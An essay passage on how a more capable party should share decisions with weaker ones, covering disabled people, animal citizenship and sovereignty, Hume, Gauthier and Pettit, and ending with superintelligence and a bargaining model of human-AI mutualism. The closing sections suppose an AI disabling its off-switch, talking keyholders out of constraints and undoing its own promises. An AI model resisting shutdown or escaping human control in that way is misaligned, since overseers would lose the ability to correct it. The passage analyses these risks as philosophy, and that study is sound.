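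*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission Among People With Mental Illness*, by Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022), reports a French trial of 394 people. Peer workers, who had themselves recovered from mental illness, helped half of them write down their wishes for a future crisis. Within a year, hospitals had compulsorily admitted 27% of this group and 40% of the others. The peer workers may have succeeded because they had less reason than the doctors to steer patients towards what was convenient for the hospital, though the trial did not test this explanation.

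Most of these patients could make their own decisions when they were well, so the results are weak evidence about someone who has never been able to read or speak. Compulsory admission is also only a rough measure of whether a person's wishes counted. Suppose the man with Down's syndrome takes his flat and sometimes runs out of money, but is glad he moved. If a trial measured only his safety, researchers might conclude that he would have been better off with the guardian.

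## Animals: members of a shared community or communities of their own

People make most of the important decisions in the lives of the animals they keep, and many in the lives of animals they have never seen. Animals will not grow up to make these decisions themselves, as children do, and they cannot argue their case in words. Any arrangement for sharing decisions with them therefore has to work for a less capable party that will never match people's abilities or speak for itself.

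Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's *Zoopolis* (2011) starts from the view that every animal able to feel has a right not to be harmed or killed for human benefit. Many philosophers reject this, including some who think that moral status rises with mental capacity. In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) admit they have little new to say about that dispute. They ask what else people owe animals because of how people and animals live together. In their view, dogs and wolves have the same moral status, but a woman has a duty to feed her dog and no duty to feed the wolves in the mountains.

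### Three relationships and three statuses

Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that domesticated animals already belong to human society, but as a caste that exists to serve everyone else. People took the animals' ancestors out of the wild, bred them to need human care, put them to work, and left them no way to live independently any time soon. They argue that when a society has brought in human beings as slaves or indentured labourers, justice requires it to accept them as full members, and sending their descendants away would not put things right. Citizenship is the usual legal way to make someone a full member, so Kymlicka and Donaldson would extend it to cows, dogs and hens.

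Domestication also makes citizenship feasible, because it favoured animals that could trust people, communicate with them and live close to them. People could not share a community in this way with spitting cobras or blue whales.

Some animal rights advocates conclude from the same history that domesticated breeds should be allowed to die out, because they regard any use of animals as exploitation. Kymlicka and Donaldson would instead make domesticated animals citizens. A cow would have a right to stay, to medical care, to safe work and a retirement, to have her interests counted in the common good, and to be rescued in a disaster. When officials told people fleeing Hurricane Katrina to leave their pets behind, many refused to go. Federal law now requires emergency services to prepare to rescue companion animals, but not farm animals.

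Citizens have duties too. A dog would have to learn not to bite or jump up at people, and sheep might keep the grass short around solar panels if the work suited them. Kymlicka and Donaldson warn that people might enforce these duties strictly while finding excuses to ignore the animals' rights.

Wild animals, by contrast, mostly avoid people. They find their own food, raise their own young, and often depend on a particular habitat. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, treat sovereignty as a protection against conquest, colonisation and foreign rule, and wild animals face something very like these whenever people clear a forest. Donaldson and Kymlicka would therefore recognise wild animals' sovereignty over the land and water they live in. People would have to stop extending roads, mines and settlements into it, stop polluting it from outside, and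 keep any growth in their own population within areas they have already developed.

Crows, rats, urban foxes and squirrels fit neither description. They live among people, but nobody bred them to, and they take no part in cooperative life with humans. Donaldson and Kymlicka call them liminal animals and offer them "denizenship", a status like that of a foreigner with a secure right of residence. Denizens may stay, but they have weaker claims to help than citizens, and nobody has to train them to behave well. Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, a critical reply to their book, points out that under this scheme a city could still try to keep newcomers out but would have to tolerate any that got in.

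Under the theory, the way a more capable party should share decisions with a less capable one depends on what it has done to that party and whether that party can live without it, rather than on the size of the capability gap. Wolves and sheepdogs are about equally far behind people at planning and prediction, but wolves get a territory of their own while sheepdogs get a place in a society shared with people.

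### How dependent agency works

A dog can't vote or sign a petition, so Donaldson and Kymlicka rely on dependent agency, in which people interpret an animal's wishes, much as the sister did for the woman by the canal.

Suppose an old dog called Bess stops at the park gate every winter morning and refuses to go in. She has a preference, but it isn't clear what it is about. Her owner knows that she loved the park in summer and has lately been licking her paws, so he guesses that the salt on the icy path stings. He then offers her alternatives. If she goes in happily across the grass and stops again when they reach the salt, he can keep his guess. If she refuses the grass as well, but goes in willingly on days when a certain bulldog is absent, he was wrong about the salt. Either way, he changes the walk to suit her.

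So far, Bess has only a considerate owner. Her behaviour would affect a shared rule if she were one of twenty dogs that balked at the same path, their owners discussed it, and the council stopped using salt there. The dogs wouldn't know that the council exists, but the rule would have changed in their favour because of what they wanted.

Scientists don't have to rely on guesswork for some of these steps. *Horses Can Learn to Use Symbols to Communicate Their Preferences* (2016) describes how Cecilie Mejdell and colleagues trained 23 horses to touch one of three boards, meaning "blanket on", "blanket off" or "no change". The horses tended to ask for blankets in cold, wet weather and to do without them when it was mild. This is persuasive evidence that they understood the boards. If a horse had touched the same board whatever the weather, that would have suggested that the trainers had misread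 it.

Other researchers measure how much an animal wants something by how hard it will work to get it. In *Frustrations of Fur-Farmed Mink* (2001), Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Clare Clarebrough let mink push weighted doors to reach various extras. The mink worked hardest for a pool of water, and shutting them out of it raised their stress hormones about as much as withholding food did.

That is good evidence that mink want to swim, but the question arose from fur farming. Kymlicka and Donaldson complain that animal welfare researchers usually accept the purpose an animal is kept for and look for ways to make it less stressful. Kymlicka and Donaldson would first find out whether an animal wants to live with people at all, and would let animals try living partly apart from people. They expect that most horses would choose to spend less time with people and many dogs more. Giving the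 animals open gates and enough land would test these predictions.

People are most likely to misinterpret what animals want when they have something to gain. Bill and Lou were oxen that ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. In 2012, Lou injured his leg, and Bill refused to work in a yoke with another ox. The college decided to kill both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. When a nearby sanctuary offered to take them for free, the college said the move would be too stressful for them. It could have checked this by driving them to another field and seeing how they coped, and it had no evidence that they would rather die than move.

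Sympathetic interpreters can also go too far. Kymlicka and Donaldson read Bill's refusal as a wish to retire alongside his friend, and mention photographs of the two oxen resting together in a field. They may well be right, but Bill might have disliked the new ox, or been unsettled by the change, and still have enjoyed pulling a light cart. Someone could have checked by offering him a different partner, then some work alone, then a free choice between the cart and the field where Lou was. If he had chosen the cart, the sympathetic reading would have been mistaken as well.

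An animal's first choice can also be misleading if the animal has never tried the alternative. A hen that has spent her life in a cage may stay in it when someone opens the door, but an observer can learn very little about her preference from this until the hen has spent some time outside. As with disabled people, continued resistance or a different reading by an independent observer suggests that the first reading was wrong. Even when the reading is correct, acting on it may harm the animal. Bess would certainly eat a bar of chocolate, but it could kill her, so her owner should take it away.

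### Four days at VINE Sanctuary

Animals on farms have too few choices to show much about how they would like to live with people. *Animal Agency in Community* (Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, 2020) therefore studied VINE, a sanctuary for formerly farmed animals on 100 hilly acres in Vermont. VINE housed more than 600 animals of about 18 species and let many of them mix freely.

Eight researchers from philosophy, law, politics and geography spent four days there in late April 2018. They used ethnography, which means learning about a community by taking part in its life. They helped to build fences and hand out food, took notes, photographs and videos, and asked the staff about the animals' histories. They had questions but no hypotheses to test. Afterwards they pooled their notes and sorted them by theme. The table lists some of the animals' choices that they recorded, alongside decisions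 that people still made.

| Matter | What animals chose | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Ducks took over a coop meant for roosters. Two chickens moved into the infirmary and wouldn't leave when they recovered. | Where the outer fences run. A rooster who is careless about predators must sleep indoors, though he tries hard not to. |
| Company | A sheep lives with the alpacas instead of the other sheep. Two emus keep to themselves. | Which newcomers to admit, and which cows are too boisterous for the area that all the species share. |
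| Routine | An elderly cow waits until the others have left the barn, then goes in to eat the grain a carer has saved for her. | When to feed and examine the animals, and when to give injections. |
| Family | Some birds hide their nests and raise their young. | Whether to separate or sterilise animals whose mounting endangers others. Most males arrive already neutered. |

Where an animal sleeps falls within its own sphere of decision, and even a fairly strict farmer might let it choose. The stronger evidence for shared decisions comes from cases where animals changed what people did. Carers used to approach birds in the open to check their health, but because of how the birds reacted, they began checking them as they came out of the coop in the morning. VINE normally encourages frail cows to live on the gentler lower ground, but one frail cow showed so clearly that she wanted to join the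 herd in the upper pasture that the staff let her go. Other cows ask to move between the two areas by standing at the gate until someone opens it. Blattner and colleagues think this openness to negotiation matters as well as the result.

People can still refuse, and the animals have no one else to turn to. The cows at the gate have something like a right to make a request, and the staff grant the request when they consider it safe. An animal can neither agree to nor reverse sterilisation, the most drastic decision, which the staff regard as a last resort and a serious loss of freedom.

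One episode shows how hard it can be to tell who changed a community. After VINE had taken in many roosters, some rescued from cockfighting, the staff noticed that bullies were beginning to dominate. They brought in 90 hens and reported that the mood changed almost overnight. Blattner and colleagues give the hens most of the credit, saying the hens preferred the less violent roosters and so made aggression useless for gaining status. That may be right, but people decided to bring in the hens, and the account relies on the staff's recollection, with no second flock for comparison.

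Much of the study has this weakness. It covers only four days in one season, and many of the best stories come from people who run the sanctuary and believe in its aims. Two of the authors disclose that they had made modest donations to it. Several passages attribute complicated attitudes to animals, such as an alpaca's disapproval of his son's friendship with a pig, where a simpler explanation might do. Blattner and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and somewhat speculative, and warn that cruelty and selective breeding may have shaped what the animals now want.

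The study does not count how often the staff understood a request and refused it. If a sanctuary recorded every apparent request, how the staff interpreted it and what they did in response, outsiders could judge how much influence the animals had.

The visit also could not show whether the animals wanted to live with people. Fences keep most of them in, and one of VINE's founders thinks the cows would happily explore beyond theirs. The Muscovy ducks can come and go freely, so their returning is better evidence, but they might return for food and safety rather than human company. The more modest but still useful finding is that ordinary carers, without special equipment, changed some of their rules in response to animals that did not understand what a rule was.

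### Whether a citizen has to understand citizenship

The political theorist Bernd Ladwig (2015), in *Animal Rights*, agrees that domesticated animals are members of a political community, that its laws should serve their good as well as ours, and that a particular state should be answerable for them. But he objects to calling them active citizens. On his view, rights protect interests, and an animal can't have an interest in taking part in politics because it can't form the idea of a political community. A dog chasing a ball in a park may get strangers talking and so help bring about a new bylaw, but it doesn't intend to influence politics.

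Kymlicka and Donaldson answer that following a norm doesn't require reflecting on it. Dogs learn not to lunge at joggers or steal picnics, and people also follow most norms out of habit. This shows that animals can live by shared rules and adjust to them, but not that they help to write the rules, which was Ladwig's point.

A better reply to Ladwig is that animals can influence decisions in two ways. A fox that raids a henhouse causes the farmer to build a stronger fence, but the fox has no say in the decision. The birds at VINE also caused a change without understanding it, but the carers made that change because the birds disliked the old practice. An animal can have a share in a decision in this second way if people treat what it wants as a reason. Ladwig is probably right that it can't value the share as such, but it can value the result, so being consulted is worth something to it.

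Hooley (2018), in *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals*, argues that both sides have made political agency too important. He separates citizenship as membership from citizenship as responsible political agency. A newborn baby is a citizen only in the first sense, and ancient Rome gave some of the peoples it absorbed citizenship without the vote. Hooley would make domesticated animals citizens in this first sense. He denies that they are political agents, but thinks they should have political representation and their preferences should count in decisions.

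If he is right, the disagreement about the word "citizen" has few practical consequences for animals. It has more for people, because Ladwig's threshold for active citizenship excludes someone with advanced dementia. He accepts this but insists that such a person remains an equal member. Advocates of supported decision-making would object that the person can still take part with help. Donaldson and Kymlicka can agree with them without making an exception for humans, which is an advantage of their view.

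An older worry is that animals would make democracy worse because it needs citizens who can control their impulses by reason. Plato made fun of cities so free that horses and donkeys barged into anyone who didn't get out of their way, and he thought such freedom ended in tyranny. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2014), in *Unruly Beasts*, reply that everyday civility rests mainly on habit, empathy and cooperation, which people share with many social animals. The oxen Bill and Lou, for example, were strong enough to crush a student against a wall, but their college let students work beside them every day because everyone trusted the oxen to be careful.

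Kymlicka and Donaldson accept that societies also need people who reflect on their norms, since habit alone would never have ended slavery. They add that reasoning can be dangerous too, because people have used theories of racial purity and heresy to silence their compassion. Their reply still leaves a difference between human and animal citizens. Hens can show that they hate being grabbed, but they can't notice that the rules of a whole society favour people, so the only members of a mixed community who can criticise those rules are the ones who benefit from them.

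More recent work has focused on whether animals should take part in politics themselves or have people represent them. Representation has already been tried on a small scale. Until 2010, the Swiss canton of Zurich employed a lawyer to act for animals in cruelty cases. The last one, Antoine Goetschel, represented a pike that an angler had struggled for about ten minutes to land, arguing for its interests without being able to consult it. In March 2010, about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to introduce such lawyers nationwide.

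In *Animal Agora* (2020), Donaldson argued that representatives aren't enough and that domesticated animals should help shape the shared world themselves. She proposed public commons where people and animals could meet outside their usual roles, as owner and pet or farmer and livestock, and reshape the place together. Eva Meijer's *When Animals Speak* (2019) applies a similar idea to conflicts with wild animals, such as the geese around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and treats their movements and resistance as part of a political exchange. Angie Pepper disagreed in *Political Agency in Humans and Other Animals* (2021), arguing that other animals don't meet the conditions for political agency. In *Doing Politics with Animals* (2023), Donaldson and Kymlicka continued to defend making decisions with animals as well as for them.

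These are mostly arguments about how institutions ought to work, and few of the institutions exist. A fair test of one would give the animals several ways to respond and specify in advance which responses would require the people running it to change their plans. Without that commitment, an animal commons might be a pleasant place to live but give the animals no say in how it is run.

### Wild animals' claim to a place

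Alasdair Cochrane objects to giving animals different rights according to the group they belong to. He would base an animal's rights on its own interests and capacities. Governments affect wild animals when they license fishing or burn coal, so he thinks wild animals, too, should have representatives in politics. In their reply, Donaldson and Kymlicka largely agree, and say their theory already requires institutions to represent wild animals when human decisions affect them.

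Donaldson and Kymlicka disagree with Cochrane about land. By their account, he gives every individual, human or animal, a strong right to move about the earth, and gives groups only a weak right to keep others out. He would count wild animals' interest in their habitat, but weigh it against the interests of people who want to use it. He also observes that animals neither know nor respect borders.

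Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that freedom to roam the world is worthless to a hogfish on the Belize barrier reef or a swift fox on the Saskatchewan prairie, because neither could live anywhere else. The freedom would mainly benefit people, who could move into the animals' habitats. Europeans relied on similar reasoning when they took land in the Americas. Animals may not know where a border is, but people can draw boundaries that suit them because their movements are fairly predictable. Wildebeest follow the same routes as the rains come and go, and large predators hold territories big enough to feed them.

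It is harder to say who the sovereign would be. A savannah contains lions and gazelles, which have no common aims and don't form a community in any ordinary sense. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that sovereignty is a tool for protecting interests, and that a group doesn't have to get on well to have it. Lions and gazelles have opposed interests during a hunt, but both lose if someone ploughs up the savannah. Human states also contain groups that barely tolerate each other but need the same land.

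This is a convincing reason to keep people out, but it stretches the word "sovereignty", because no animal governs the savannah or could negotiate over it. Wild animals would have a sphere of their own, in which each acts for itself and the more powerful party leaves them alone.

Cochrane's approach could protect habitats almost as well as a firm boundary if people gave animals' interests enough weight, but people would do the weighing and would gain from giving them too little. Each new road might seem worth the small harm to the foxes, and after fifty roads there would be no prairie left. A firm boundary doesn't depend on people judging every case fairly. It will sometimes rule out a project that would have done more good than harm, but that loss is acceptable when the more capable party both judges the case and benefits from the decision.

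### Whether sovereignty abandons animals to suffering

Leaving wild animals alone also means leaving them to starvation, disease and predators. Donaldson and Kymlicka also answer criticism from the philosopher Oscar Horta, who considers life in the wild a permanent humanitarian catastrophe and compares wild communities to failed states. Many species produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die early. If a female cod lays five million eggs in her life and the population stays level, about two of her young will survive to replace her and a mate.

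Donaldson and Kymlicka say that ending predation would mean turning nature into a zoo. To stop falcons from eating songbirds, people would have to keep the two apart, feed both, and control where they went and how they bred. It can be right to pull a struggling drunk back from a cliff because he soon regains his freedom, but the birds would never regain theirs. Captive wild animals often resist for years by escaping, attacking their keepers or refusing to perform, so their resistance is more than a brief fear of strangers.

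They also compare wild communities with human countries. Murder rates are almost a hundred times as high in some countries as in others, yet nobody thinks Japan would be justified in taking over Honduras to make it safer. Hondurans have an interest in running their own lives as well as in staying alive, and powerful countries could easily use safety as an excuse for conquest.

This comparison fits some animals much better than others. An elephant may live for decades and know its range well, so it would lose a great deal if its life were more managed. Most cod die before they have had any life to direct. Donaldson and Kymlicka concede in a footnote that many animals of such species have little chance of a flourishing, autonomous life. They answer that rescuing these animals would destroy the independence of those that do have such a life. Caging them would do that, but it isn't obvious that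 every possible form of help would.

They do allow some help. A walker may free a trapped deer, and people may stop a plague that threatens a whole ecosystem. Since the late 1970s, European governments have scattered baits containing rabies vaccine and have eliminated the disease in foxes across much of the continent without catching them. Cochrane suggests putting medicine in a waterhole to spare animals a slow and painful death. He thinks wild animals have a claim to health care and to protection from predators, but that cost and the predators' needs usually outweigh it. In practice, both sides would now leave most of nature alone.

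Cochrane would disagree with Donaldson and Kymlicka if people learned to prevent a great deal of suffering without confining any animals. Cochrane would then have to conclude that animals' claim to protection holds more often. Donaldson and Kymlicka say predation should be accepted "for the foreseeable future", which suggests that their answer might change too. For now, the strongest reason not to intervene is that people understand ecosystems poorly and can do enormous damage by accident. That reason weakens as the more capable party learns more, but an elephant's interest in leading its own life remains just as strong.

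### A say in shared rules, or an own sphere

The three statuses give animals different decision rights, and leave different decisions with people.

| Status | What the animals get | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen (a dog or a hen) | A say in shared rules, through people who interpret their responses and act on them | What the responses mean, and when safety or other members' interests override them |
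| Sovereign (a wolf or a reef fish) | An own sphere, the territory, which people may not settle or manage | Where the boundary runs, and when a disaster justifies crossing it |
| Denizen (a crow or an urban fox) | Secure residence and freedom from training, but little say in how the city develops | How to discourage newcomers and settle conflicts over food and space |

Leaving animals a community of their own is more robust than including them in a shared one. People can stay out of a wolf's forest without understanding the wolf, but a hen in a shared community loses her say whenever her carer misreads her or stops paying attention. A guide dog's handler at least has her own safety as a reason to heed the dog, while a hen's carer usually has no such reason. The case for a boundary grows stronger as the capability gap widens and the animals' signals become harder to read.

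Less capable parties can live in a community of their own only if they can manage without the more capable one. If people opened the gates and left, most hens would soon die, because people have bred them to depend on human care. Citizenship is for those who can no longer live independently, so a more capable party that makes others dependent on it can't fulfil its duties by leaving them alone.

Boundaries also fail to protect a community when outsiders can harm it from a distance. People could keep every boat away from the Belize reef and still kill its corals by burning coal thousands of miles away, which warms the sea. The fish would then need someone to represent them when people decide how much coal to burn, so even a sovereign community needs some say in decisions made outside its territory.

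## Depending on the goodwill of a more capable party

If people broke every promise to protect the fish of the Belize reef, the fish could not punish them. People might one day be as helpless against a far more capable agent. Even if it treated them well for centuries, they would still have reason to ask whether it owed them more than kindness, and what they could do if the kindness ended.

### Creatures too weak to resist

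The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures living among people. They are too weak in body and mind to resist or to make people feel their resentment, however badly they are provoked. Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing and would have to hand over whatever people wanted.

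Hume used "justice" chiefly to mean the rules of property and promising, which he thought owe all their moral force to their usefulness. People are somewhat selfish and most goods are scarce, so everyone does better when people leave each other's possessions alone and keep their word. But people would gain nothing by respecting the property of creatures who could never retaliate. *Hume on Resentment* points out that these creatures are rational enough to obey orders and to resent their position, so they lack only power.

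Hume said that people plainly stand in this relation to animals. Europeans, he added, had been tempted to imagine themselves equally far above the native peoples of America, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Their claim of superiority was false, like the ones behind colonial trusteeship. He thought women usually escaped the creatures' fate, even where men were strong enough to impose it, because men wanted their company.

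Hume also considered the opposite extreme, in which everyone cares about others as much as about himself. He asked why he should "bind another, by a deed or promise," if he knew the other person already wanted to help him. So on his view, justice is useful between parties who need each other and care about each other only somewhat. A far more capable agent could make justice useless by no longer needing people or by coming to care about them completely. People might find it hard to tell which had happened, because they would have no enforceable promise in either case.

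The stricter the duty of humanity is, the better the creatures' position. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that Hume considered some duties of humanity, including a father's duty to look after his children, as binding as any debt. He points out that eighteenth-century British law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants. Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, also thinks it is a mistake to read Hume as leaving the weak unprotected. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, asks how much protection humanity in Hume's sense offers.

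Even under a very strict duty of humanity, the creatures would be cared for like animals in a good zoo but would have no say in decisions. A pauper whose parish refused to help could appeal to a magistrate with power over the parish, whereas the creatures could appeal only to the people who were mistreating them.

### Justice as mutual advantage

The philosopher David Gauthier built a moral theory on the idea that justice must benefit everyone bound by it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that rational people would accept limits on their behaviour because each does better when all do so. This gives even a selfish person a reason to be just, but only towards people whose cooperation is worth having. As Sugden notes, Gauthier accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality."

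Gauthier thought there were limits to what the strong could demand. He tells a story about masters who grow tired of paying for whips and guards. They free their slaves, who agree to go on serving them in return for better treatment. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep a bargain they accepted only because they were in chains. Gauthier concluded that rational people will willingly keep an agreement only if the bargaining started from how well off each side would have been without the other. But this gives the masters a reason to be fair only if they need willing servants, and they would not need them if they had machines to do the work.

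Critics call the exclusion of people who can't contribute the Vulnerability Objection. The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf replied in *Strategic Justice* with a game, which *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes. In each round, one player produces something and decides how much of it to offer a partner. An active partner can refuse the offer and destroy the whole product, but an inactive partner can do nothing. Everyone is inactive in some rounds, just as everyone is sometimes ill, so they all do better if producers always give half to their partners, active or not. The players enforce this by remembering who has cheated an innocent partner. They offer the cheat nothing when he is the recipient and refuse his offers when he is the producer.

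Eriksson objects that producers share with inactive partners only because they expect to be inactive themselves one day. If they could tell which people would always be inactive, they would do better to exclude them. Vanderschraaf had argued earlier, in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), that a system of mutual advantage need not require everyone to contribute, and that the real danger is including too many creatures. But a system that can include the vulnerable does not necessarily guarantee that it will, a distinction that *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* also draws.

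Eriksson's objection fully applies to a far more capable agent, which could easily identify people as partners who would never again have anything to offer. A young doctor has a selfish reason to support good care for the old, because she will be old herself. The agent would have a similar reason to treat people well only if it expected to become the weaker party one day, perhaps because a successor would surpass it and treat it as it had treated people.

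In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum rejected the idea that justice depends on mutual advantage. She argued that theories based on this idea confuse the people who choose the principles of justice with the people those principles are for. If productive equals choose the rules for their own benefit, everyone else depends on charity. She argued instead that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum of certain capabilities, including health, play and some control over their political surroundings, even if nobody profits from providing them. She extended a version of this to animals. She also thought people cooperate partly because they are sociable and care about justice.

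Nussbaum's view gives a much better account of what a disabled child is owed. It also supports giving her a say, since political control is one of the capabilities on the list. But Gauthier was trying to explain why someone who cares only about himself should be just, and Nussbaum's view gives such a person no reason to be just. If a far more capable agent didn't already care about human dignity, people could correctly tell it that it was acting unjustly, but it wouldn't change how it acted.

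### Power that nobody uses

Suppose a slave has an easygoing owner who never gives her an order. Nobody interferes with her, yet it would be strange to call her free. Her owner could sell her tomorrow, so she has to watch his moods and keep him pleased. The philosopher Philip Pettit used cases like this to distinguish interference from domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that freedom requires the absence of domination.

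One person can also interfere with another without dominating them. In one of Pettit's examples, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When she asks for the key at midnight and he refuses, he interferes with her choice, but he is following her instructions and she can end the arrangement. Pettit thinks the laws of a good democracy are like this, because citizens can contest them and share control over them.

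The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since looked for ways to ensure that a superintelligence would be friendly. Sparrow argues that this would leave the main problem unsolved, because people would still be in the position of pets, even if their owner were kind.

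Someone might reply to Sparrow that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interests. He answers that a benevolent dictator does the same, and the dictator's subjects are still unfree if they can't resist him. Another reply is that the AI could ask people what they want and do it, like a government serving its citizens. But a government has to do more than listen. If it fails to convince the citizens, they must be able to stop it and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Researchers worry about making a superintelligence friendly precisely because they expect that nobody could stop it.

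This applies to the veto in the off-switch game. If the machine could disable the switch whenever it stopped expecting to learn anything from the person, she would have the veto only as long as the machine let her keep it. On Sparrow's view, she would be unfree even if the machine never disabled the switch.

Sparrow also uses Pettit's eyeball test, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people would pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He concludes that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously has a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it.

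### Whether domination could be worth accepting

In a response in the same journal, *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) points out that Sparrow's argument works equally well against God. A perfectly good God would never mistreat people, but could interfere with them whenever he chose, and they could neither overthrow him nor look him in the eye as equals. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like him to exist.

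Some people would accept it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. The comparison also leaves out what people would most need to know about a superintelligence, which is whether it is good. God is good by definition, but people would have to find this out about the AI, and they couldn't remove it if they were wrong.

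Luck mainly argues that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone can still interfere with them for the right reasons. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. A superintelligence that could act against humanity's interests would stop the attack, while one that could never do so would let it go ahead. Luck thinks the future in which the attack is stopped is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates people. He compares the AI's power to that of parents over their children, which the philosopher Anca Gheaus defends because children couldn't be brought up well without it.

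The example shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from committing an atrocity, but not that whoever does so should be free of all control. Police officers can stop a murderer and still answer to a court. Parents' power is limited too, since other adults can take a child away from them, and the child will grow up. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of master. His argument still weakens Sparrow's claim that domination alone would make a friendly superintelligence disastrous. People might reasonably accept a good master if the alternatives were bad enough, but Luck doesn't explain how they could recognise one.

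### Promises that the stronger party could undo

A superintelligence might try to free people from its own power by binding itself. It might announce, for example, that it would never interfere in religion, family life or the government of towns. If it could withdraw the announcement the next day without consequence, people would know more about its intentions but would be no freer.

A constraint on the stronger party is more effective when that party can't remove it alone. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, and they row on with wax in their ears while he begs them to let him go. This works because the crew control the ropes. A superintelligence could similarly give people in ten countries the keys to its power stations. But this would constrain it only if it couldn't build more power stations or persuade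 the keyholders to give in, and it would probably be very good at both.

Some bindings can be undone, but only slowly or at a loss to the party they bind. If the superintelligence had to give a year's notice before breaking its promise, the notice would protect people only if they could use the year to organise resistance. If breaking the promise would automatically shut down half its factories, it would keep its word as long as the factories were worth more to it than whatever it could take from people. Both bindings work by giving the weaker party leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to impose a loss it cares about.

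Designers could instead try to make the AI incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow accepts that people might stay free if the AI could not act against their interests. But he doubts that designers could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with such limited desires would count as a real agent. Luck answers the second doubt well by pointing out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than real agents. A more serious problem is that fixed desires would preserve any mistake the designers made about what people's interests are.

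In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson argued that a large enough group of citizens could always combine to enslave the rest, so if the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, everyone is always dominated. It might therefore seem unfair to require a superintelligence to bind itself in a way that nobody could ever undo. But a million citizens would have to find each other, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out, while a single agent only has to change its mind. Pettit allowed that domination comes in degrees, so a superintelligence would dominate people less if it found its constraints harder to undo. However, people might be unable to judge how hard that would be, because it plans so much better than they do.

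### What each side gets if bargaining fails

Many people hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other, so that their relationship stays good for both. Biologists call a relationship that benefits two species a mutualism. In the November 2026 preprint *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni uses bargaining theory to work out when that hope would fail.

His argument depends on the difference between what a party had before the two met and what it gets if bargaining fails. Suppose a woman lives comfortably alone on an island until a much stronger man arrives and takes over the only spring. If they can't agree, she will have to live on rainwater. She will therefore accept any deal better than rainwater, even one that leaves her much worse off than before he came. The deal is peaceful and both prefer it to no deal, but it isn't a mutualism. Ordinary bargaining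 theory doesn't require the bargaining to start from her life before the man arrived, though Gauthier would.

In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The payoff to people is

$$u_H(x)=1-e^{-sx}$$

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive. If *s* rises to 5, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

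The AI also needs something from people at first, such as their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose sustaining these takes a share of 0.1. The AI is fully productive if people get at least that much, but otherwise produces only a fraction θ of what it could. So θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

An AI that doesn't care about people might produce 100 units if it had all the resources and full human support. If θ is 0.7, it could keep everything and produce 70 on its own. If it gave people a quarter of the resources, it would produce 75 and they would get a payoff of 0.71, so both would gain. But it would never give them more than 0.3 of the resources, because it would then produce less than 70. In general, it will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources.

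| The AI's independence (θ) | What it produces alone | The most it would give people | Their payoff at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 85 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

People need 0.2 to be as well off as before, and sustaining what they supply takes only 0.1, so the larger figure sets the limit. Exchange can benefit both sides only if

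$$\theta<1-\max(0.1,\,0.2)=0.8$$

The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. If it became ten times as productive, it would produce ten times as much both with and without people's help, so the most it would give them would stay the same. The limit matters because Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will also be more independent.

People may get a bad deal even below the limit. Suppose θ is only 0.3, so the AI depends heavily on people, but if bargaining failed their payoff would fall by half, from 0.63 to about 0.32. If the AI had nearly all the bargaining power, it would give them little more than the 0.1 needed to keep them working. Their payoff would then be about 0.39, and they would accept it because that is more than 0.32.

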